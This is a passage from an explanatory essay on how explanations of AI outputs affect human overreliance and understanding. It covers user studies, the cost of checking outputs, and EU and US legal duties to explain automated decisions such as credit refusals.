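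The estimates in the table come from statistical models and are not percentage points. A positive estimate means overreliance was lower in the second condition, and the evidence is clear where the interval excludes zero.

| Comparison | Mazes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only, then highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Suggestion only, then highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
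| Suggestion only, then highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written path, then highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written path, then highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 1 cent, then 50 cents per maze | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

People who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. A highlighted path clearly reduced this overreliance only in hard mazes, where it saved the most work. An exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy there. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same route, but people had to trace them through the maze word by word, and the directions made no detectable difference to overreliance compared with the suggestion alone.

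In the fourth study, 114 people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In the fifth, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with the suggestion alone and earning fewer with an explanation added. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

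In one exploratory condition, seen by only 15 people, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%. This design is hard to reproduce outside a laboratory because an AI that could mark its own errors could usually avoid making them.

These results suggest that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to spend, not just a fixed weakness in how people think. But the mazes resemble the lease far more than the pump, because every explanation was accurate and anyone who followed a wrong path to the wall knew the AI had made a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know whether their findings extend to high-stakes work or to decisions with inherent uncertainty.

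### When a check is worth making

In the mazes, a check always revealed the error if the person completed it, so only its cost varied. At work, a check may be cheap and still miss most errors. It pays on average when

chance of error × chance that the check reveals it × loss from the error > cost of the check.

Suppose the AI gets 2% of rent figures wrong, reading the clause always reveals the error, and each wrong figure takes the firm 120 minutes to correct. Checking then saves an average of 2% × 1 × 120 = 2.4 minutes per figure. That justifies a 20-second look at a highlighted clause, but not a 10-minute search through the lease to find it. If a wrong rent would spoil the sale of the building and waste 6,000 minutes of work, checking would save an average of 120 minutes, so even the 10-minute search would be worthwhile.

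For the pump, suppose 20% of alerts are false and each false alert leads to 600 minutes of needless work. Checking an attribution chart would take the engineer 15 minutes and reveal only one false alert in ten. The chart would save 20% × 0.1 × 600 = 12 minutes on average, which is less than the time it takes to check. It isn't worth her time, even though the pump model is wrong ten times as often as the lease model and each error takes up five times as much time.

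Pump alerts can still be worth checking. If a technician with a vibration meter needs 40 minutes and catches nine in ten false alerts, the visit saves 20% × 0.9 × 600 = 108 minutes on average. The engineer would do better to send the technician than to study the chart.

The formula doesn't account for correct advice that people reject because of a check. Suppose the chart also makes the engineer dismiss 2% of the correct alerts, and each resulting breakdown wastes 3,000 minutes. The average loss is then 80% × 2% × 3,000 = 48 minutes per alert, four times what the chart saves. Some of these numbers would be hard to estimate in a real factory, especially the chance that a check reveals an error, because the errors it misses may leave no record.

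Checking is also more useful when the AI is less accurate. This fits Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which recruiters spent the most time per application when their AI was right only 75% of the time.

### A readable formula is not a check

Some operational predictions come from rules that people can read. In *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at the university, distinguishes three kinds of explanation: explanations of how a model computes its output, which engineers want for debugging; causal explanations; and explanations that give people enough confidence to use the model.

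A common formula estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from nine main pieces of information, including age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking history. The engineering explanation is simple because the formula only multiplies and adds. The causal explanation is simple too, because cholesterol and blood pressure affect the risk of a heart attack. Doctors also trust the score, partly because they can act on it, for example by prescribing a drug that lowers cholesterol.

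In complex models, these explanations can differ. One model that predicted hospital deaths relied on facts such as a visit from a priest. An engineer would want to know this, and the predictions were accurate, but a priest's visit does not cause death. Shah worries that doctors who see such an explanation will stop using a good model and fail to call the family in time. A medical cause would not help them much either if it is too late to treat the patient. He thinks they only need to know that the model was right nine of the last ten times.

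Even with the heart score, a doctor can check only part of the result. The score applies a known rule to a few inputs, so she can confirm the arithmetic or notice that the file lists a smoker as a non-smoker. But she cannot confirm that this patient will have a heart attack within ten years, and the drug she prescribes may prevent it. To judge the prediction, she relies on how well the formula has worked for other patients, much as the engineer relies on the record of past alerts.

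### When people open the evidence

An easy check helps only if people do it. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied this by giving 208 online participants eight claims each to fact-check, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage, and participants could click to open the two documents behind its verdict. About a third of participants got no further explanation. The rest got an explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty, and both kinds referred to passages in the documents. Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

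Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations partly replaced reading the documents, since 83% of the group without an explanation opened everything, compared with 57% of those with verdict explanations and 55% of those with uncertainty explanations. When asked what they had based each decision on, participants named the evidence 68% of the time, while those with a written explanation named it about 60% of the time.

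People used the AI's explanation more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong. They turned to the documents when an explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. Those who trusted the AI less also relied more on the documents. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

The explanations did not detectably change overreliance. Participants relied on wrong verdicts 32% of the time with uncertainty explanations, 39% with verdict explanations and 36% with neither. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2023), found worse results. People judged only 35% of claims correctly when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, compared with 54% when they saw retrieved passages instead and 49% in the baseline condition. Showing the evidence next to the explanation may account for the improvement, but the models and tasks also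 differed.

Warren and colleagues' design may have understated how much people prefer evidence. In early pilot sessions, participants had unlimited time and judged the claims themselves, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The experimenters then changed the task to draw attention back to the AI. As a result, the study measured when people rejected a verdict, but not whether they could have found the right one.

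People open the evidence much less often when it is on another website. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions with answers from an AI that was right half the time. When an answer came with links, people clicked a link in only 22% to 28% of cases, and 189 people never clicked one. Links still reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%, while an explanation without links raised it to 83%.

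When people clicked, they spent about twice as long on the question. If the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they had links but did not click. More careful people may have clicked more, so the links may not explain the whole difference. People who opened a source still usually gave the wrong answer, but the experimenters had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

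Warren and colleagues suggest that people opened more documents in their study partly because these were in the same window. Fact-checking may also have seemed more important to participants than answering trivia questions.

### Where documents become hard to check

The rent clause is close to an ideal case, and many questions about documents are harder. For example, *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) notes that when tools such as ChatGPT and NotebookLM cite a source, the user still has to decide whether the cited text supports the statement. A link from the £4,200 figure might lead to a real clause that sets the rent for a different shop.

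Better selection of passages can help. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked AI answers about police, legal, scientific and financial documents. They rated the usefulness of passages from a purpose-built tool at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for those from a standard retrieval method. Passage length was still a problem with the purpose-built tool. One short passage named a police officer under a heading about the use of force but left it unclear whether he had used any, while long passages were hard to interpret. The ratings do not measure how many wrong answers people caught.

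Highlighting can make errors harder to notice. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which a language model highlights key facts in the question and in its own reasoning. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Highlights cut their average time from 62 to 47 seconds and raised their accuracy on correct answers from 79% to 84%. But on incorrect answers, accuracy fell from 72% to 55%, apparently because the highlights made answers more convincing.

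With the error rate and loss from the lease example, people who became 17 percentage points less likely to catch an error would lose an average of 2% × 17% × 120 minutes, or about 25 seconds, per answer. That is more than the 15 seconds saved, although they would also reject fewer correct answers.

Omissions are harder to find than mistakes. If an AI lists four of a tenant's obligations from a 90-page contract, an employee can check each one against its clause, but she may have to read the whole contract to find a fifth. She could also confirm the rent in the clause the AI highlighted and miss an amendment at the back that replaces it. Fok and Weld point out a similar limit in their mazes, where a valid path proves that a route exists, but a path through a wall does not prove that no route exists.

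In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) present a tool that splits an AI's answer and the source papers into separate claims, then marks claims in the answer that the papers do not support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. They tested it with 26 NASA scientists and engineers, who edited AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars missions. Each person used the tool for one draft and ordinary source citations for another.

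People trusted the AI less with the tool (3.68 on a seven-point scale) than without it (4.22). But they kept about as much of the AI's text. The average similarity between draft and final version was 0.75 with the tool and 0.73 without it, where 1 means no changes. They also found the tool less usable, and they had a target of 20 minutes per draft. The similarity score counts changed words, so it doesn't measure whether they fixed the errors that mattered. The tool can also miss omissions. In a test on other papers, it found 88% of the claims that human readers had marked.

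People sometimes agree on what a document says but disagree about what it means. A lease might require the tenant to keep the shop "in good repair", and an AI might conclude that the tenant has to replace the roof. An employee checking this can confirm in seconds that the clause exists, but if the landlord and the tenant read it differently, she may have to wait months for a court to decide. By contrast, an engineer who gets an alert that a pump is leaking can check it by walking over and looking at the floor.

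## Which explanations does the law require?

European and American laws require some organisations to explain their decisions to the people affected, such as refused loan applicants. These applicants can't see the score or the model, so they depend on what the lender tells them, whereas an engineer who doubts an alert can inspect the pump. Separate rules cover the explanations that organisations owe their own staff and financial supervisors.

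The main European laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers refusals of credit.

| Rule | Who explains | To whom | What they owe | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The organisation that makes the automated decision | The person affected, if she asks | How it used her data to reach the result | 2018 |
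| AI Act, Article 13 | The company that supplies a high-risk system | The organisation that uses it | Instructions for interpreting the output | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly the supplier | Staff who oversee the system | The means to understand and override it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The person affected, if she asks | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Disputable: August 2026 or December 2027 |
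| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The refused applicant | The specific main reasons | 1970s |
| Model-risk guidance | The bank | Its supervisor | Evidence that it understands and controls its models | Varies by country |

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that national or EU law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

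Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about the decision's significance and likely consequences for her. She has to ask for this information, and the organisation normally has a month to reply.

The word "solely" could be read as exempting most lenders. If a credit agency calculates a score and a bank decides what to do with it, the agency can argue that it made no decision, and the bank can argue that its decision was not automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A consumer who had been refused credit because of a SCHUFA score asked how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the data it used and their weights as trade secrets.

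The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a contract. Otherwise the consumer would have no one to ask for an explanation, because the agency that calculates the score doesn't make the final decision and the lender generally doesn't know how the score is calculated.

It is less clear how strongly a lender must draw on a score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, but the Court set no percentage that would settle the case of the invented loan officers, who followed the model's advice on 87 of 100 loans. It also left open how much information counts as "meaningful", as the law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

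### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The CJEU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her any more than it already had.

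The agency had told her little of use. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score and other information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that this did not explain the result. But Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligation, even though the agency had provided no further information since the ruling.

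CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert said it should disclose the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate.

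The CJEU instead held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and in a form the person can easily understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation is concise and intelligible enough.

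The Court based this conclusion on the purpose of the right. People need an explanation so that they can understand the reasons for a decision well enough to give their point of view and contest it properly. For the same reason, an organisation cannot avoid the duty by arguing that its calculations are complicated.

A simple formula may still count as an explanation. The Court objected to the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula", and the invented lender's two-line rule is not complex. Sending it to an applicant would probably satisfy the Court as well as any other explanation could. A list of weights for 800 inputs would contain far more information, but the applicant would learn much less from it. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was short and easy to read, but CK could not work out from it why she had failed.

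### Who can check the explanation

CK's case also shows that an organisation can give an explanation that doesn't fit its decision. The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless if companies could give incorrect information. The CJEU replied that CK could obtain the credit profile the agency had actually produced for the mobile operator. If this differed from the result the agency had reported to her, the agency would have to explain how it had reached the actual result.

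However, the Court did not endorse the expert's idea of giving her other people's scores. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or data about third parties, it must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever that would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

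So a regulator may be able to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but the person who receives it often can't. This could matter for post-hoc methods such as LIME, which only approximates the model. A poor approximation would not describe the principles "actually applied". The Court did not discuss any particular method, so the level of accuracy it would require is unknown.

### Counterfactuals as a way to comply

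For credit profiling, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. They argued that counterfactuals could help the people affected without anyone having to explain how the system works internally. At that time, the GDPR mentioned a right to an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret the law but aren't binding.

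Their case is partly practical. An organisation can find a counterfactual by changing the inputs and running the model again, even if nobody can interpret the model. The recipient does not need to know how a neural network works, and the organisation reveals little of its trade secret.

A lawful explanation for CK might therefore look like this invented example: "We used your date of birth, sex and address. With an address in another district and everything else the same, you would have passed." Both sentences are probably necessary, because the Court also requires that the person can understand from the explanation which of her data the organisation used, and a counterfactual by itself mentions only the data it changes.

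In its judgment, the CJEU didn't say how many counterfactuals an organisation must give or how to choose them. The refused loan applicant from earlier, with an income of 40 thousand and two missed payments, would have got the loan with either an income of 60 thousand or one fewer missed payment. If one of the missed payments is a mistake in her file, only the counterfactual about missed payments is likely to alert her to it. A lender that wanted to avoid a dispute about its records could truthfully give her only the one about income. The CJEU left it to the national court to decide what was sufficient for CK, so lenders can't be sure that one convenient counterfactual will be enough.

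### The AI Act's duties to users

The AI Act adds obligations for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. It also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Other systems count as high-risk because they are part of products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I.

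Article 13 requires the supplier to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also give that organisation instructions covering matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output.

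Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Neither article expressly requires an explanation of every output. A supplier might comply with an opaque model if it told loan officers in the instructions how accurate the score was, which applicants it worked badly for and how to treat a borderline result. The qualification "where applicable" suggests that legislators expected some high-risk systems to have no explanation tool, although one could argue that an officer can't interpret a score correctly without knowing what produced it. Legislators seem to have asked for enough information to use the output properly and left open how much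 of it must be an explanation.

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties to these dates in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Many guides still give August 2026, the original date for Annex III systems.

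### Article 86 and its uncertain date

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation. According to the official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, she may ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that these effects harm her health, safety or fundamental rights.

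The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. If a lender decides an application by score alone, the GDPR probably covers the case. Article 86 is more useful when a loan officer considers the score but also interviews the applicant and makes the decision herself. The GDPR right may not apply then, because the decision is not solely automated, but Article 86 would require the lender to explain the score's role and the officer's main reasons.

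Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, and not even all of those, since it leaves out critical infrastructure. A system that recommends chemotherapy doses would probably be high-risk as a medical device under Annex I. A patient could not use Article 86 to find out why it recommended her dose, although her doctor might benefit from Articles 13 and 14. (Medical law may separately require the doctor to explain the treatment.)

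It is hard to say when the right in Article 86 begins. The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable, and the law firm A&O Shearman says in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone apply from that day. On this reading, people have had the right since August.

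Article 86 concerns decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but under the revised timetable, the rules that classify these systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that Article 86 already covers credit scoring because Annex III names it. A lender could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

A transitional rule in the Omnibus helps the lender. For high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The rule covers the whole Act except the prohibited practices, so it appears to include Article 86. Read literally, it would mean that a lender using an older scoring model might have no obligations under Article 86 even in 2028, as long as the design had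 not changed significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

It therefore seems safer for an applicant to plan around December 2027, although the wording of Article 86 supports August 2026 and a court may eventually choose that date. In the meantime, she would do better to rely on the GDPR if it covers her case.

Consumer groups have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information people receive must enable them to challenge AI decisions effectively.

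### Credit refusals in the United States

The American rule is narrower than the European ones but more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must either give the applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The duty also applies when a person makes the decision without AI.

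An American lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, according to the same commentary. American law therefore requires much less than the CJEU does, since an applicant who reads "length of residence" doesn't learn how the lender used it or what would have changed the result.

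The commentary also suggests two ways to find the principal reasons for a low credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. In either case, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Both methods are simple feature attributions.

The choice can change the answer. Suppose another applicant to the invented lender earns 38 thousand and has missed one payment. She gets 19 points for income and loses 10 for the missed payment, so her score of 9 is one point too low to pass. Suppose also that applicants who only just passed had an average income of 50 thousand and an average of 1.4 missed payments, which gives them an average score of 11.

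| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Difference | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 19 | 22 | −3 | 25 | −6 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −5 | −5 | −14 | +4 |

Her main problem is the missed payment if she is compared with all applicants, but her income if she is compared with those who just passed, because her payment record is better than their average. The commentary accepts both methods, so two lenders with the same formula could lawfully give her different main reasons for the same refusal. She would have got the loan with either an extra 2,000 of income or no missed payment.

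A counterfactual alone might not satisfy the American rule. The applicant who scored 0 would have got the loan with an income of 60 thousand, but compared with the average applicant, her income accounted for only 2 of the 17 points she was short. A lender that mentioned only income would leave out the principal reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues Regulation B, took the view in circulars of 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't use a model that is too complex for the lender to identify the specific reasons for refusals. Lenders that rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to confirm that these are accurate, and the CFPB warned that this may not be possible for less interpretable models.

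The second circular dealt with lenders that pick the nearest reason from the CFPB's sample form. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. The circulars set out the bureau's reading of the law, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B. Lenders would still have that duty if the CFPB withdrew both circulars, although they would have less guidance on what counts as specific.

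### What banks owe their supervisors

Financial supervisors care more about whether a bank understands its models than about why it refused one applicant. A bank can lose a lot of money by applying a faulty model to thousands of loans, even if it sends every refused applicant a proper letter.

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a guideline on model risk, E-23, in September 2025. It covers AI and machine learning as well as traditional models and takes effect on 1 May 2027. Institutions have to rate the risk of each model and match their controls to that risk, so a complex model that decides who gets a mortgage should get closer scrutiny than a simple one that forecasts branch visits.

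American regulators revised their guidance in 2026. The earlier version, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011, asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning that competent people who had not built a model should examine it critically and have enough influence to get it changed. Banks also had to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand its workings, limitations and main assumptions.

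A bank could meet much of this standard by testing a model on new data and comparing it with simpler models. Explanations may help the bank's reviewers find faults in the model. But the documents are for specialists with access to the model, and they give a refused applicant nothing she can use.

### Using an explanation to contest a decision

An organisation can comply with these laws without showing anyone whether its decision was right. If CK learned that she would have got the phone contract with an address in another district, she still would not know whether people at her address are less likely to pay their bills. A list of principal reasons has the same limitation.

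This limitation looks more serious if Buijsman is right to doubt that current feature attributions and counterfactuals really explain a system's output. Organisations could then fulfil their legal duties without telling people what they need to know to dispute the conclusion drawn from their data.

One reply is that people can contest a decision without proving that the prediction was wrong. According to the CJEU, the right of access exists partly so that people can check that an organisation's data about them are correct and lawfully processed. An applicant can therefore use an explanation to get a mistake in her file corrected. If her sex changed the decision, she may have a claim for discrimination even if the prediction was statistically accurate. CK could also have sent the mobile operator ten years of paid phone bills and asked for a person to review them.

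This reply seems right for errors in the data and for plainly unlawful factors. It is weaker when the data are correct but the model gives a lawful factor too much weight. To show that, the applicant would need to know how often people like her repay, and only the lender has those records. The GDPR lets her contest such a decision and ask for a person to intervene, but it doesn't require the lender to give her evidence about the model's accuracy for people in her position.

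The reply also depends on the explanation mentioning the relevant factor. If an address stands in for ethnicity, neither a counterfactual about income nor a letter that gives missed payments as the main reason will reveal it. An applicant usually can't discover this kind of discrimination from her own case, but a regulator or consumer group that can compare many applicants' results has a much better chance.

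## Do explanations help people understand the system?

A lender can send an applicant a lawful explanation without finding out whether she understood it. Researchers usually test understanding by asking people to predict what the system will do with a new case. For example, someone who understands the invented lender's formula can work out that an applicant with an income of 50 thousand and one missed payment scores 15 and gets the loan.

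Researchers call a system simulatable if people can predict its outputs, which is a looser sense of the word than Lipton's. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case with its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that case.

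Both versions of the test are easy to design badly. If the system is usually right, people can predict its output by working out the right answer themselves, without understanding the system. If experimenters explain the same case they test people on, the explanation may reveal the output.

### Predicting film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each network was right in half the test cases, so knowing the true answer didn't help participants predict the network's answer.

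In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the network's outputs and predicted its output for 16 or 32 new ones. They then studied the first 16 again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for altered cases, first without explanations and then with them.

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME. Anchor gives a short rule, and the system nearly always gives the same output for cases that meet it. The prototype method shows the most similar known case, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of small changes that would reverse the output. The composite explanation combines the other four. The table shows the change in students' accuracy in percentage points. The two middle columns split the answers one way, and the two right-hand columns split the same answers another way.

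| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant. LIME helped with income records (95% interval roughly 2 to 20 points), and prototypes helped with altered cases (roughly 1 to 18 points). Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons, so I would want to see both replicated. The intervals are wide because the study had only 39 completed tests, and some of the other methods may have effects too small for it to detect. Practice may also account for part of any gain, because no group repeated the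 tests without explanations.

In one of the failures, the network classified a review as positive when it called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network switched to negative. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as sufficient for a positive output, but this doesn't show what happens when the word is removed. LIME had given all the changed words tiny weights, so a switch looked unlikely. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right for this case.

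Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Students rated the composite explanations among the best, but these did not clearly improve their predictions. A developer who only asks users whether an explanation makes sense may therefore learn little about whether they understand the system.

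### Seeing the whole model and missing its mistakes

LIME and Anchor describe a model without showing its internal workings. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues instead tested what happens when people can see the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear formula. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

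In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments from the Upper West Side of New York. For each of 12 further apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best, as expected. That formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, which people could learn quickly. But those who saw the eight-input formula guessed worse than everyone else, including people who saw no formula.

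The last two apartments tested whether people would correct the model's mistakes. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), and their own estimates were worse as a result. For the less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no detectable difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's price.

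The other three experiments examined why this happened.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the formula correct its mistakes less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No detectable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's predictions, and half saw a warning about unusual layouts | Yes without the warning, no detectable difference with it |

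(The answers for the first two experiments are for the apartment with three bathrooms.)

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The formula may have distracted people from the odd layout. People may also have set their own price close to their guess of the model's prediction. Those who could not see the formula seem to have wrongly assumed that it would allow for the layout, so they guessed too low a prediction and then gave a more sensible price. This second reason can't be the whole explanation, because the difference also appeared in the fourth experiment, where nobody had guessed the model's prediction beforehand. The effect of the warning fits the first reason, but such a direct warning might help inattentive people whatever the cause.

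The participants were laypeople working with one formula and a few unusual apartments, so the results may not apply to an experienced surveyor. Still, the results show that predicting a model's output and judging whether it is right are different skills. A person can know that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom without asking whether anyone would pay that for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment.

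### Two methods can rank the same inputs differently

The participants who saw the formula at least knew it was the one the model used. People given a post-hoc explanation also need to know whether it is faithful to the model, because they may understand an unfaithful explanation and still be wrong about what produced the output.

One reason for doubt is that different methods often give different reasons for the same output. The invented lender's formula shows how this can happen for the applicant with an income of 38 thousand and one missed payment, who scored 9. The gradient method measures how fast the score changes with each input. Gradient × Input multiplies that rate by her value for that input, and SHAP compares her with the average applicant.

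| Method | Income | Missed payments | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | −10 | Missed payments |
| Gradient × Input | 19 | −10 | Income |
| SHAP | −3 | −5 | Missed payments |

The gradient ranking also depends on the units. If the lender recorded income in hundreds of thousands, the gradient for income would be 50 and income would rank first, even though applicants' scores would not change.

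All these numbers are correct because each method measures something different about the formula, which is easy to see with a formula this short. But if a model is opaque, a person who gets two different rankings can't easily tell whether the methods are measuring different things or one of them is wrong about the model.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees mostly ignored differences in the scores that methods gave to inputs, which they considered impossible to compare. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output.

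Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. One of their datasets describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. The models had to predict whether COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, had rated each defendant high or low risk. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants (a negative correlation). The gradient method and Gradient × Input, whose explanations also differed for the loan applicant, were among the pairs with consistently strong disagreement.

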